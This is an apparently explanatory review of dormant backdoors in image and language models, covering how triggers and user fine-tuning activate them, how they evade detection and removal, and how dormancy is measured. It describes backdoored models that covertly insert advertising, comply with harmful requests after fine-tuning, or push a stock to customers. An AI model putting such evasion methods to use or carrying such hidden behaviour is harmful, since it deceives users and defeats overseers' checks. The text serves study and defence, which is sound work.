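# Dormant Backdoors in AI Models: Activation by Trigger and Adaptation, Detection and Removal

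## What is a backdoor, and in what ways can it be hidden?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that produces behaviour chosen by an attacker under conditions the attacker set. The condition is usually a pattern in the input, called the *trigger*. For example, an image classifier with a backdoor might sort ordinary photographs about as well as any other classifier, but put nearly every photograph with a small white square in the corner into one class the attacker had chosen, called the *target class*.

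Some published backdoors respond to their trigger only after the user has adapted the model to a new task, so testing the model as downloaded can find nothing even if the tester has the trigger. Researchers call such backdoors stealthy, a word they also use for several quite different properties.

### How a backdoor differs from a mistake

The best-known early case is a backdoored detector of US traffic signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained it on photographs that included stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled those photographs "speed limit". The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered photographs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and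 the detector classified a photograph of it as "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

Later papers report the same two quantities. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. An attacker wants clean accuracy close to that of a model without a backdoor and an attack success rate close to 100%, and the drop in clean accuracy can be tiny. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, put a patch backdoor into ResNet18, a common small image network, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 94.7% for the model without the backdoor, and the attack success rate was 100%.

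A backdoor is a connection between a trigger pattern and an outcome, both chosen in advance, that someone has built into a model's weights. Adversarial examples, which Gu and colleagues describe as "bugs in non-malicious models", are different: an outsider computes a faint change to an image that makes an untampered model misclassify it. Gu and colleagues formalise the user's check on a model F as a requirement that its accuracy on a validation set D reach some threshold, A(F, D) ≥ a*. If no image in D carries the trigger, this requirement does not constrain how F classifies triggered images, so a backdoored model can pass.

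The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines backdoor poisoning by its effect, the misclassification of samples that contain a particular pattern. It also reports that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. A network learns to link yellow squares with speed limits in the same way as it learns to link octagons with stopping. Detectors therefore have to assume, for instance, that the trigger is a fixed pattern or that it is the strongest feature in the data, and they can fail when that assumption is false.

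### Why people build on other people's models

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most users download a *backbone model* that someone else has trained on general data, then adapt it. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million such models in its public repository in 2025. According to a newer Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, the repository held 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family by August 2026, with roughly 180 to 210 more added each day. Fortune (2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's open models in six months. Automated systems inflate some download counts, but the number of derivatives alone suggests that one compromised backbone could affect many other models.

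*Adaptation* is anything the user does to fit the backbone to a task. Full fine-tuning continues training on the user's own data and can change every weight.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. The backbone multiplies its input by a weight matrix W of size d × k, and the adapted model multiplies it by W + BA instead, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the user trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

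Prompt learning also leaves the weights fixed, but learns an addition to the input. This can be a sequence of learned vectors in front of the text for a language model, or a border of learned pixels around every picture for an image model. If f is the frozen image backbone, g is the function that adds the border, and h is a fixed table that maps the backbone's classes to the user's, then the adapted model's output for an image x is h(f(g(x))), and training changes only g. A backbone trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, distinguishes 1,000 classes, so a user with ten classes assigns each of them to one of the 1,000 and ignores the rest.

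The adaptation method affects whether a backdoor planted in the backbone survives. LoRA and prompt learning leave the planted weights unchanged, although the parameters they add can alter the weights' effect. Full fine-tuning can overwrite the planted weights. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack that relied on frozen layers. Its success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user retrained all the layers.

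### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this literature is a malicious provider who trains or alters a backbone and publishes the weights. After that, the attacker has no control over the user's data or training. To exploit the backdoor, the attacker must get a triggered input to the adapted model, for example by putting a sticker on a sign or sending an image to an online service.

Assumptions about what the provider knows vary widely. *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) attacks language models and assumes the provider knows nothing about the user's task. Jin and colleagues assume the provider can anticipate the kind of task, and the meaning of the target class, well enough to collect a small dataset in advance. For pneumonia detection, a limited set of public chest X-rays would be enough.

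In *BADBONE*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption for BadBone, their attack on users of prompt learning. One of their experiments indicates how much the attack depends on that assumption. They prepared a backdoor with photographs of faces and then adapted the model to CIFAR-10. The trigger still worked 79.26% of the time, but clean accuracy was 11.50%, barely better than guessing among ten classes, so a user would be unlikely to use the model. The attack also relies on the user following the class mapping that the provider recommends. According to a news account of the work, Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

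### Four senses of stealth

An author who calls a backdoor stealthy may mean that people do not notice the trigger, that the backdoor is dormant, that detectors miss it, or that removal methods leave it in place. In practice, a backdoor can have some of these properties without the others.

A backdoor can be hidden by making its trigger hard to notice. Chen and colleagues wanted a backdoor that users would not recognise, and one of their concerns was that a strange word makes a sentence read badly and draws attention. Some image attacks replace the visible patch with slight warping or a small reduction in colour detail. BppAttack, which reduces colour detail, barely alters the picture. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 40.5 decibels between original and triggered images, against 25.8 for a patch, where higher means closer to the original. But BppAttack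 left a stronger trace than the patch inside the network, where their index of how strongly individual channels both respond to the trigger and influence the output averaged 21.0 for BppAttack and 16.2 for the patch. None of the ten attacks they compared left the smallest traces in all three of the places they measured, which were the image, the internal features and the parameters.

A secret trigger word in a text model can be identified by someone who does not already know it. The detection procedure in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) used the weights of the fine-tuned models and ranked the true trigger first in all fourteen runs on ordinary backdoors.

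A backdoor is *dormant* when it shows no backdoor behaviour because a required condition is missing. In a loose sense, any backdoor is dormant while its trigger is absent, but the harder cases also need adaptation. A dormant backdoor can still have a visible trigger, such as BadBone's white square in the bottom right corner of the picture. Dormancy also does not guarantee that a backdoor will survive defences. Jin and colleagues tried seven defences on their own dormant backdoor. Six either did not reliably remove it without a substantial loss of usefulness, or failed after further benign fine-tuning. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, detected and repaired the backdoored CLIP models, but it is specialised for CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their captions.

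Whether a backdoor escapes detection depends on both the detector and the model. The BadBone experiments tested MNTD, a detector made up of classifiers trained to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Of these classifiers, 98% and 100% flagged the two backdoored models built on a network called BiT-M-RN50, but only 2% and 6% flagged the two built on ResNet18.

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) studies a setting where several parties jointly train one model on separate data. It argues that any definition of stealth should start from the defender's perspective and knowledge. For example, one attack in that setting kept its planted signals no larger than the largest clean signal, but a defender can still find them easily by flagging everything above the 99% quantile of clean signals.

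A backdoor that was never dormant may also be hard to remove. Gu and colleagues retrained the later layers of a backdoored US traffic sign network to recognise Swedish signs. The backdoor had a visible trigger and had been active from the start. After retraining, the trigger still reduced accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop of only 2.5 points in a clean network retrained the same way. Part of the backdoor had therefore survived.

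Removing a backdoor can also make the model less accurate. CLP, a method that prunes suspicious channels from a network, suppressed BadBone in a ResNet18, but accuracy on the user's task fell from 77.52% to 52.10%. Whether that backdoor counts as removable depends on how much accuracy the user can give up.

A failed attack can look like a stealthy one. When Tajalli and colleagues moved BppAttack from ResNet18 to ViT-Small, a network of a different design, one measure of how much the trigger disturbs the internal features dropped from 1.91 to 0.022. But attack success also dropped, from 99.8% to 3.47%, so there was little left to detect. For the same reason, inactivity is not evidence that a backdoor is dormant until someone has shown that it activates once the missing condition is met.

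### The BadBone definition and the four cells

Yang and colleagues combine several of these properties in their definition of a stealthy backdoor. In their threat model, such a backdoor is "unlikely to be activated under inadequate conditions", meaning that it acts only when prompt learning and the trigger are both present. It should also be hard to detect, and robust against detection and removal. The definition does not cover the trigger's appearance. It is a reasonable account of what an attacker would want, but results should be assessed separately for each property, because a backdoor can stay dormant as intended and still be easy to detect or remove.

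The two conditions can combine in four ways. The figures below are for BadBone's targeted attack on ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18, with CIFAR-10 as the user's task. Figures in parentheses are for a clean ResNet50.

| | No trigger in the input | Trigger in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Model not adapted | Ordinary behaviour: 72.03% accuracy on the original task (76.15%) | Dormant: 0.10% attack success (0.10%) |
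| Model adapted | Ordinary behaviour: 91.04% accuracy on the user's task (51.58%) | Backdoor acts: 98.66% attack success (12.44%) |

A typical one-condition backdoor needs only the trigger, so it would already act in the top right cell. A *two-condition backdoor* acts only in the bottom right. The clean model's 12.44% there does not indicate a backdoor, since about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images belong to the target class anyway.

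The left-hand column, which users normally look at, does show a slight sign of the backdoor. The backdoored ResNet50 scores four points lower than the clean one on the original task, which a user could notice by comparing its score with the published figure. On the user's own task, it scores far higher than the clean model. Yang and colleagues attribute that kind of gain to their use of clean images from the task while planting the backdoor.

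The claim of dormancy rests on the top right cell, where BadBone's evidence is weaker than it looks. BadBone also reports how often the unadapted models misclassify triggered images. For ResNet50, the rate is 24.16% for both the backdoored and the clean model, and the rates for the other two networks also match to the second decimal. Yet the backdoored ResNet50 has an accuracy of 72.03%, so it misclassifies 27.97% of untriggered images, and adding a white square in the corner should not make it more accurate. Loading the clean model twice during evaluation would produce this pattern, though there may be another explanation. Until somebody repeats the measurement, the 0.10% deserves less weight than the 98.66%.

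When testing BadBone, Yang and colleagues ran all three of their detectors, including MNTD, on models that had already gone through prompt learning. These models were adapted and lacked only the trigger, so dormancy before adaptation cannot explain what the detectors missed. Help Net Security instead attributes the clean scans to timing, which would put them in the top row: the user scans the download, finds nothing, and only then customises the model.

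## How can a backdoor need both a trigger and adaptation?

A model's behaviour can depend on both the weights a user downloads and how the user adapts the model. A check before adaptation examines only f_θ(x), the output of the released weights θ on an input x, so it can miss behaviour that appears only after adaptation. After full fine-tuning or LoRA, the user runs f_{θ+Δ}(x), where Δ is the change that training made to the weights. Prompt learning leaves θ unchanged but gives the network g(x), the input with a learned addition, in place of x.

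Harmless training can change behaviour that has little to do with the training data, even in a model with no backdoor. Someone who plants a dormant backdoor tries to make one such side effect predictable. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an untampered copy of the smallest chat model in Meta's Llama 3.2 family. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 13.9% to 32.6% after training on programming tasks, but fell to 8.8% when it was trained on questions about medical research instead.

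### A toy score

Suppose a model computes a hidden score for every input. The score starts at 0, rises by 2 if the trigger is present, and rises by 2 if the user has adapted the model. The backdoor acts only when the score is above 3, so it needs both.

| Model | Trigger | Score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | Absent | 0 + 0 = 0 | Ordinary |
| Not adapted | Present | 2 + 0 = 2 | Ordinary: the backdoor is dormant |
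| Adapted | Absent | 0 + 2 = 2 | Ordinary |
| Adapted | Present | 2 + 2 = 4 | The backdoor acts |

Now take a clean model in which the trigger has no effect, so that s = 2a. Before adaptation, the clean and backdoored models behave identically on every input, with or without the trigger. The same harmless adaptation, applied to both, then makes them differ. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) stresses that even a defender who already knows the trigger can try it on the released model and see nothing wrong.

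A defender who could read the score would do better here, because the trigger produces a 2 in the backdoored model and a 0 in the clean one. But that trace depends on how the toy adds things up. Two other formulas give the same behaviour in all four cells. With s = 4ta, the trigger leaves no trace in the released model. With s = 2t + 2ta, the released model contains a complete backdoor worth 4, partly offset by a counterweight of 2 that adaptation removes. A defender cannot distinguish the three versions from behaviour alone, although a detector that examines a network's internals might succeed on one and fail on another.

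In the toy model, adaptation also always adds the same amount. In practice the amount depends on the user's data and method, and it can be close to zero. One of Gloaguen and colleagues' planted behaviours appeared in 48.3% of answers after fine-tuning on medical questions, but in only 0.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They attribute the failure to Alpaca's ordinary answers, which train the model directly against the planted behaviour. Full fine-tuning may also work against the backdoor by reducing the trigger's contribution of 2 while adding the other 2.

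Real networks have no single threshold either. A classifier compares scores for many classes, and the outcome varies from picture to picture, so papers report rates. Adaptation can also change which outputs exist. In the toy example, the attacker's chosen behaviour is available from the start but falls short of the threshold. The first attack of this kind worked by leaving that output out of the model before adaptation.

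### What the provider assumes about the user

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced the *latent backdoor* in *Regula Sub-rosa*. The provider links a trigger to the internal features of a class that the released model cannot output, and the user completes the backdoor by adding that class. In their example, a provider plants a trigger for Elon Musk in VGG16, a popular image network that has no class for him. If Tesla later adapts the network to recognise its employees and includes Musk as a class, the new system identifies anyone wearing the trigger as Musk.

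The attack works only if the user adds the target class and leaves the early layers frozen. The second assumption was reasonable at the time because providers usually recommended which layers to freeze, and tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested retraining only the last one. The provider needs examples of the target class but none of the user's data. Yao and colleagues also imagine "speculative" backdoors, planted for a class that might become worth attacking years later.

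The latent backdoor is dormant only in a fairly weak sense. A tester cannot see the target class in the released model's output because the model does not have that class yet, but Shin and Park point out that triggered inputs already produce markedly different internal features. The backdoor also depends heavily on the frozen layers and stops working when the user retrains the whole model.

*Hibernated Backdoor* (2022) describes an attack that can work even if the target class is present from the start and the user retrains the whole network. The released model classifies triggered inputs correctly, but the provider has prepared its weights so that ordinary training on clean data also moves the model towards activating the backdoor.

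The attack assumes a division of labour. A company buys a face-recognition model, inspects it and builds it into a product, and customers then fine-tune it on their own devices. The company cannot fine-tune it for them because their photographs are private, and the customers lack the computing power and expertise to look for backdoors, so nobody inspects the adapted model. This is plausible for phones and smart locks, but it is a strong assumption in general. The attack also requires the model's provider to collect data similar to the customers', such as public photographs of faces. A company that could collect similar data could adapt and inspect a test copy before shipping. In a targeted variant, only particular fine-tuning samples activate the backdoor, which in effect adds a third condition.

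Shin and Park's *deferred activation* attack started from the observation that fine-tuning a language model on unrelated data often partly undoes its safety training. They had seen something similar with backdoors. When a model had been trained to remove a backdoor, further training on clean data often restored part of it. Their attack exploits this by planting a backdoor and then suppressing it in a way that later training easily undoes. The version of the toy with the counterweight illustrates this attack.

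They assume a user who already runs the model and occasionally updates it with new data. They report that the backdoor returns no matter which layers the user updates, although their tests keep the original classes and change only the pictures, for example by distorting them. They present the method as the first to conceal a backdoor's function and later restore it. Two years earlier, however, *Hibernated Backdoor* had described a model that ignored its trigger until it was fine-tuned, and their table of related attacks omits that paper.

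Shin and Park's formal definition has one requirement for each cell of the toy example. The released model may misclassify only a small share of ordinary inputs, and may put at most a share ε of triggered inputs into the attacker's class. After fine-tuning, the model should still classify ordinary inputs correctly, and should put triggered inputs into the attacker's class. The limit ε would still allow a released model that puts every triggered picture into some wrong class other than the attacker's, even though they describe the dormant model as behaving normally on all inputs.

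In all of the 2026 attacks, the provider anticipates the user's adaptation while preparing the weights. The attacks differ in how much the provider has to guess correctly.

BadBone's backdoor needs a prompt learned by the user as well as a trigger. The prompt is added to the input picture, so adapting the model this way doesn't change its weights. Earlier attacks on prompt learning put the backdoor into a ready-made prompt, so users could avoid it by learning a different one. BadBone's backdoor works with prompts that users learn themselves. Yang and colleagues found that it worked whether the prompt was a border around the picture or a patch on it.

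The attacker, who provides the model, still has to expect the user to apply prompt learning and must have data like the user's. The main experiments made the second condition easy to meet. Yang and colleagues randomly split each dataset's training images in half between the attacker and the user, so the two sets differed only by chance. In a further test, the attacker prepared the model with a different collection of everyday photographs that had matching classes, and the backdoor still activated.

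*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes much less. It assumes that the provider has no access to the user's data and no knowledge of the task. The provider relies on two regularities: a concept such as "dog" has a similar internal representation across datasets, and most users fine-tune in much the same way. The provider can therefore use public pictures in place of the user's data, and the backdoor depends more on the fine-tuning process than on any particular dataset.

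The claim that the provider needs "no prior knowledge" is easier to accept for the user's data than for the user's classes. If a shared concept carries the backdoor into the adapted model, the user's task has to contain that concept, so the provider must at least pick a class that users are likely to have. The tests also don't cover the full claim, because Li and colleagues prepared the backdoor on ImageNet and adapted the model only to photo collections of objects, flowers, food, pets and scenes. All five are close to what ImageNet contains, unlike X-rays or satellite images.

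*Poison-then-Hide* assumes the provider knows more, namely the kind of task and the target class, but it addresses a harder setting, in which the user retrains the whole network for a task unlike its original one. The provider plants the backdoor and conceals it before release, and the user's training undoes the concealment. The released model can pass for a general-purpose ImageNet network, so the attack does not depend on the user choosing a suspiciously specialised model.

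In one experiment by Jin and colleagues, the provider and the user had different collections of aerial images, both containing the class "parking lot". Another experiment used images of tissue samples from several hospitals. Its target was "no tumor", which they chose because a missed diagnosis can delay treatment. They do not claim that the backdoor transfers to unrelated tasks. They also reran four earlier attacks in this setting and found that these often failed, with success rates of 1–3%, so a dormant backdoor that works under the assumptions it was designed for may fail when those assumptions change slightly.

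### When fine-tuning alone is enough

FAB, an attack on language models by Gloaguen and colleagues, needs no trigger in its main form, though it is often grouped with these backdoors. The released model behaves normally, but after a user fine-tunes it, the planted behaviour can appear in answers to ordinary questions. Gloaguen and colleagues tried three behaviours: mentioning McDonald's, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. In the toy example, the score would be s = 4a.

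If a backdoor needs both a trigger and adaptation, testing the adapted model on ordinary inputs won't reveal it, because the trigger is missing. FAB's main form needs no trigger, so the same test can reveal the behaviour if the test covers more than the task the user trained for. Someone who fine-tunes a model on mathematics and then checks only its mathematics could easily miss an advertisement in its travel advice. Without a trigger, the attacker never has to send the adapted model anything, but gives up control over who is affected.

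One variant of FAB needs both a trigger and adaptation. The model is meant to mention McDonald's only after fine-tuning, and only when the prompt contains the keyword "sudo". Gloaguen and colleagues found that before fine-tuning, the model mentioned McDonald's in at most 0.1% of answers, with or without the keyword. After fine-tuning, it did so in 40.1% to 68.1% of answers to prompts with the keyword, depending on the user's data, and in at most 0.4% of answers to prompts without it.

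The keyword result is cleaner evidence for a two-condition backdoor than BadBone's, because all four measurements use the same questions and look for the same phrase. BadBone's unadapted model sorts ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes and its adapted model sorts CIFAR-10 pictures into ten, so the two rows differ in more than adaptation. But the keyword result comes from one small model and three fine-tuning datasets, which don't include Alpaca, the dataset that had blocked the main form.

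The two groups disagree about what FAB assumes. Gloaguen and colleagues say that the attacker needs no knowledge of the user's data, and found that preparing the attack with data similar to the user's did not help. Jin and colleagues list FAB among the attacks that assume the original and new tasks are similar. In one of their experiments, with an image version of FAB, the backdoor was clearly active in the released model and almost disappeared after fine-tuning. Both groups may be right about their own setting, because a language model uses the same vocabulary before and after fine-tuning, so a planted phrase remains available, whereas an image classifier often gets a new set of classes.

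### Dormant, persistent and delayed backdoors

Adaptation is one of several later steps that a backdoor may need before it can activate. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) calls backdoors that need such a step "conditional" and lists compression, distillation (training another model to imitate the released one) and merging (combining the weights of several models) among the possible steps. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) deals with quantization, a form of compression that stores each weight with fewer bits. Some backdoors respond to their trigger only after quantization. In language models, quantization can also produce harmful behaviour without a trigger, much as fine-tuning does in FAB's main form.

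*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) studies a backdoor that activates when the model's owner removes the influence of certain training samples. The attacker contributes some of the training data and later requests the removal. Shin and Park had objected to earlier attacks of this type because few services offer such removal and the attacker has to act again after training. A backdoor activated by fine-tuning needs no further action from the attacker, because users fine-tune downloaded models on their own.

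A *persistent* backdoor is active from release and continues to work after fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines persistence as the survival of the planted behaviour through clean updates that the attacker neither controls nor anticipates. Training without the trigger tends to weaken the link between trigger and response, and the older attacks tested in the paper lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds. Before adaptation, a tester who has the trigger can expose a persistent backdoor in the downloaded model, but would get an ordinary answer from a dormant one.

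The toy score can represent each kind of backdoor with different numbers. Adaptation brings the score below 3 for an ordinary backdoor that fades, but subtracts too little to do so for a persistent one.

| Kind | Toy score | Released model, trigger present | Adapted model, trigger absent | Adapted model, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fades with fine-tuning | 4t − 2a | Acts | Does not act | Does not act |
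| Persistent | 4t − 0.5a | Acts | Does not act | Acts |
| Two-condition | 2t + 2a | Does not act | Does not act | Acts |
| FAB's main form | 4a | Does not act | Acts | Acts |
| Delayed | 4t, once a count is reached | Acts after the count | Does not act | Acts after the count |

The *delayed* backdoors in the last row do not involve adaptation. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that counts how often its trigger has appeared and behaves normally until the count passes a threshold. Their example is a financial chatbot that gives sensible answers about a certain stock thousands of times, then starts telling customers to buy it. They argue that such a backdoor could use everyday phrases as triggers, because early exposure does no harm. Their experiments used rare words, so the use of everyday phrases remains a proposal.

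Ding and colleagues distinguish their attack from backdoors that return after fine-tuning, because those depend on further training and not on what happens while the model is in use. Their attack keeps a count from one conversation to the next. Fixed weights can't store that count because they don't change with use, so the attacker attaches a small piece of extra logic to the model, for instance when exporting it to a file for distribution. Loading only the weights into a standard copy of the network would leave out that logic, but it would not remove a dormant backdoor such as BadBone, which is in the weights themselves.

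## How is dormancy measured?

To show that a backdoor is dormant, researchers measure the same trigger's success rate in the released model and again after adaptation. Li and colleagues, for example, report success rates of 0.11% to 0.92% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards. Low rates are harder to interpret than high ones because they can result from a dormant backdoor, a trigger that never works, a model that cannot do the test task, or a mistake in the evaluation.

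### Four measures

Let f be the model under test, x₁ to x_N the test inputs, yᵢ the correct class of xᵢ, T(xᵢ) be xᵢ with the trigger added, and c the target class. The symbol # means "the number of inputs for which".

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | ASR(f) = #{f(T(xᵢ)) = c} / N |
| Misclassification rate | MR(f) = #{f(T(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ} / N |
| Flip rate | FR(f) = #{yᵢ ≠ c, f(xᵢ) ≠ c and f(T(xᵢ)) = c} / #{yᵢ ≠ c} |
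| Clean-model baseline | Any of the above for f₀, a model without the backdoor |

For the rate before adaptation, f is the released model. For the rate after adaptation, f is the adapted model, and f₀ should have gone through the same adaptation.

Yang and colleagues use the misclassification rate to evaluate a version of BadBone that aims to cause any wrong answer instead of one target class. This rate includes the model's ordinary errors. With CIFAR-10 as the user's task, a clean ResNet50 misclassified 49.20% of images with the trigger and 48.42% without it, so the trigger, a white square, accounts for less than one percentage point. The misclassification rate is worth reporting for targeted backdoors too, because it would close a loophole in Shin and Park's definition, which allows a released model to put triggered images into any wrong class except the attacker's target.

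### What a useless trigger scores

Suppose a test set has 100 images, 50 from the target class and 50 from one other class, and a model classifies 45 of each correctly. If a trigger has no effect, the model still puts 50 images into the target class, 45 correctly and 5 by mistake, so the attack success rate is 50%. Leaving out the images that belong to the target class lowers the rate to 5 out of 50, or 10%. The flip rate is 0%, because the trigger changed no predictions.

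Jin and colleagues put the 2019 latent backdoor into a ResNet50, fine-tuned the model on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with the two classes "tumor" and "no tumor", and tested it on images from a hospital not represented in the fine-tuning data. The trigger had little effect, with a flip rate of 1.89%, even though the attack success rate was 57.02%. A useless trigger has a lower attack success rate when there are more classes. On aerial images in 21 classes, the same attack had a success rate of 5.43%, close to the one in 21 expected by chance, and a flip rate of 0.14%.

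*A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a similar measure for text, the label flip rate. A simpler correction is to subtract the share of inputs that the model puts into the target class without the trigger. In another of Jin and colleagues' experiments, the user fine-tuned a backdoored model on handwritten digits. The attack success rate for the digit 2 was 10.37%, but the model classified 10.32% of the images as a 2 without the trigger, and the trigger added only 0.04 percentage points on average.

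Both corrections compare a model with itself, so they can still mistake a damaging trigger for a backdoor. If the trigger spoils the input, a clean model will change its answers too. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, found this problem in attacks on language models whose trigger is a style of writing. On a set of news articles, a backdoored model put 95.64% of articles rewritten as poetry into the target class, but a model trained only on clean data did the same with 82.27%. They propose to report the difference between the two models:

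ASRD = |ASR(f) − ASR(f₀)|

The difference here is 13.37 points, compared with only 1.49 on a hate-speech dataset. The paper gives two reasons why clean models choose the target class at high rates. Rewriting can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and it can change a sentence's meaning enough to make the target class the right answer. When measuring dormancy, it is better to keep the sign of the difference, because a released model that chooses the target class *less* often than a clean one has also reacted to the trigger.

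The baseline depends on the trigger and on which clean model the researchers choose. For BadBone on ResNet18, a clean model adapted to CIFAR-10 put 17.02% of images into the target class when the white square was in the corner, 13.46% when the square was half as wide, and 10.74% when it was in the centre. A model that the researchers trained only on the provider's clean CIFAR-10 images scored 10.24%. This model is the fairest comparison because it differs from the backdoored one mainly in never having seen the trigger.

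Li and colleagues give no attack success rates for their clean models, which makes some of their low rates hard to interpret. Their Oxford Pets dataset has 37 breeds of similar size, so a model that recognised the breeds and ignored the trigger would have a rate of about 2.7%, because about 1 in 37 pictures shows the target breed. They report 0.12%. They may have left out pictures of the target breed, although their definition counts all triggered inputs. The released model may also be bad at recognising that breed. Or the trigger may make the model less likely to predict that breed, which would be a trace of the backdoor.

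### What zero activations can show

A tester who adds the trigger to 300 inputs and sees no activation can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the activation rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no activation is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. For n trials with no activations, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

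Three hundred frames from one video are correlated, so they amount to fewer than 300 independent trials. Images tested after the same fine-tuning run are also correlated, because a backdoor may activate after some runs and not others. To estimate how often fine-tuning activates a backdoor, a tester has to count runs rather than images. In one of Jin and colleagues' experiments, the user's data happened to contain a quarter of the images that the provider had altered, with their correct labels. Attack success averaged 46.66%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±48.89 points, so the results must have varied widely between runs. Even if none of five runs activates a backdoor, the upper bound on the share of runs that would activate it is 45%.

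The bound covers only the triggers and conditions that the tester tried. If the trigger is one word from a vocabulary of 50,000, a tester who tries 300 words at random has a 0.6% chance of including it. The bound also doesn't apply to the model after adaptation, however many tests were run on the released version.

Success rates also miss partial effects, such as when the trigger in the toy model raises the hidden score without activating the backdoor. A tester who has the trigger can look for such effects by measuring how much it raises the target class's score on average and comparing the result with that of a clean model.

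Jin and colleagues prove a condition under which a trigger leaves a prediction unchanged. If a trigger of size at most ε changes an input's vector of class scores by at most Lε, the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2·Lε. The prediction therefore stays the same if the top class leads every other class by more than √2·Lε. The theorem holds for both clean and backdoored models, and the target class's score may rise a good deal as long as it stays below the top class's score. Jin and colleagues note that the result does not imply that any particular detector will fail.

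Li and colleagues examined the scores only in a plot. Before fine-tuning, triggered pictures from ten classes lay close to ordinary pictures of the same class. Afterwards, they formed a single cluster. The plot was made with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and keeps close neighbours together but distorts distances. The plot is good evidence of a large change after fine-tuning, but a small, consistent shift towards the target class before fine-tuning would be easy to miss.

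### BadBone with the trigger alone

To test whether BadBone is dormant before adaptation, Yang and colleagues added the white square to ImageNet's 50,000 test images and ran them through the backdoored network without a prompt. The network put 0.10% of them, or about 50 images, into the target class, class number 1. A perfect classifier would also put 0.10% there, and so would random guessing, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes with 50 test images each.

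The result is at chance level, as expected for a dormant backdoor, and the sample is large enough to rule out even a modest effect. But the clean and backdoored networks have identical misclassification rates, so it is unclear which model produced the result. For the two ResNets, the table compares these rates with the same models' error rates on images without the trigger.

| Network | Version | Error without trigger | Misclassification rate with trigger | Change |
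|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Clean | 30.24% | 30.62% | +0.38 points |
| ResNet18 | Backdoored | about 34% | 30.62% | about −3 points |
| ResNet50 | Clean | 23.85% | 24.16% | +0.31 points |
| ResNet50 | Backdoored | 27.97% | 24.16% | −3.81 points |

The figures for the clean networks make sense, since a small square hides part of the picture and causes a few extra errors. For the backdoored ResNet50 to reach 24.16%, the square would have to fix about 1,900 more errors than it causes and bring the total to within a few images of the clean network's. Something similar would have to happen in ResNet18. It is much more likely that the evaluation loaded the clean model twice. If so, the 0.10% also comes from a clean model, and the trigger-alone test provides no evidence about BadBone.

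The tests before and after adaptation use different images and classes, so a better control would be to run triggered CIFAR-10 images through the backdoored network without the prompt and convert its outputs with the same class mapping. Then only the prompt would differ between the two measurements.

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can look for two signs of the backdoor in clean accuracy. First, the backdoored ResNet50 scores four points lower than the clean one on ImageNet. A user could probably detect this drop with 1,000 labelled images, which give an accuracy score a standard error of about 1.3 points. Second, after prompt learning, the backdoored network scores about forty points higher than the clean one on CIFAR-10. It also scores higher on house numbers (93.16%, compared with 57.91%) and satellite images (95.48%, compared with 75.68%). A user who also runs prompt learning on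 a trusted copy of the same network would see the gap.

Neither sign proves that a backdoor exists. ResNet18 reached 93.04% on CIFAR-10 after training on clean CIFAR-10 images alone, so an unusually high score mainly suggests that the provider has already trained the network on similar data. The gain also disappeared when the provider used a different collection of everyday photographs. The backdoored ResNet18 scored 54.16% on CIFAR-10 and the clean one 54.10%, although the backdoored network's ImageNet accuracy was still about three points lower.

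### When the released model cannot do the task

*Poison-then-Hide* has an even lower attack success rate before adaptation than BadBone. The released ResNet50 classified 0.01% of aerial images with the trigger as "parking lot", the target class. But the model classified only 2.09% of aerial images correctly, no better than guessing among the 45 classes (2.2%). A network that has not learned a task may give the same few answers to nearly every picture. If "parking lot" is not among them, the attack success rate will be close to zero with or without a backdoor.

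| Released model, as tested by Jin and colleagues | Task | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide, ResNet50 | Aerial images, 45 classes | 2.09% | 0.01% | 2.2% |
| Poison-then-Hide, ResNet50 | Tissue images, 2 classes | 54.77% | 57.63% | 50% |
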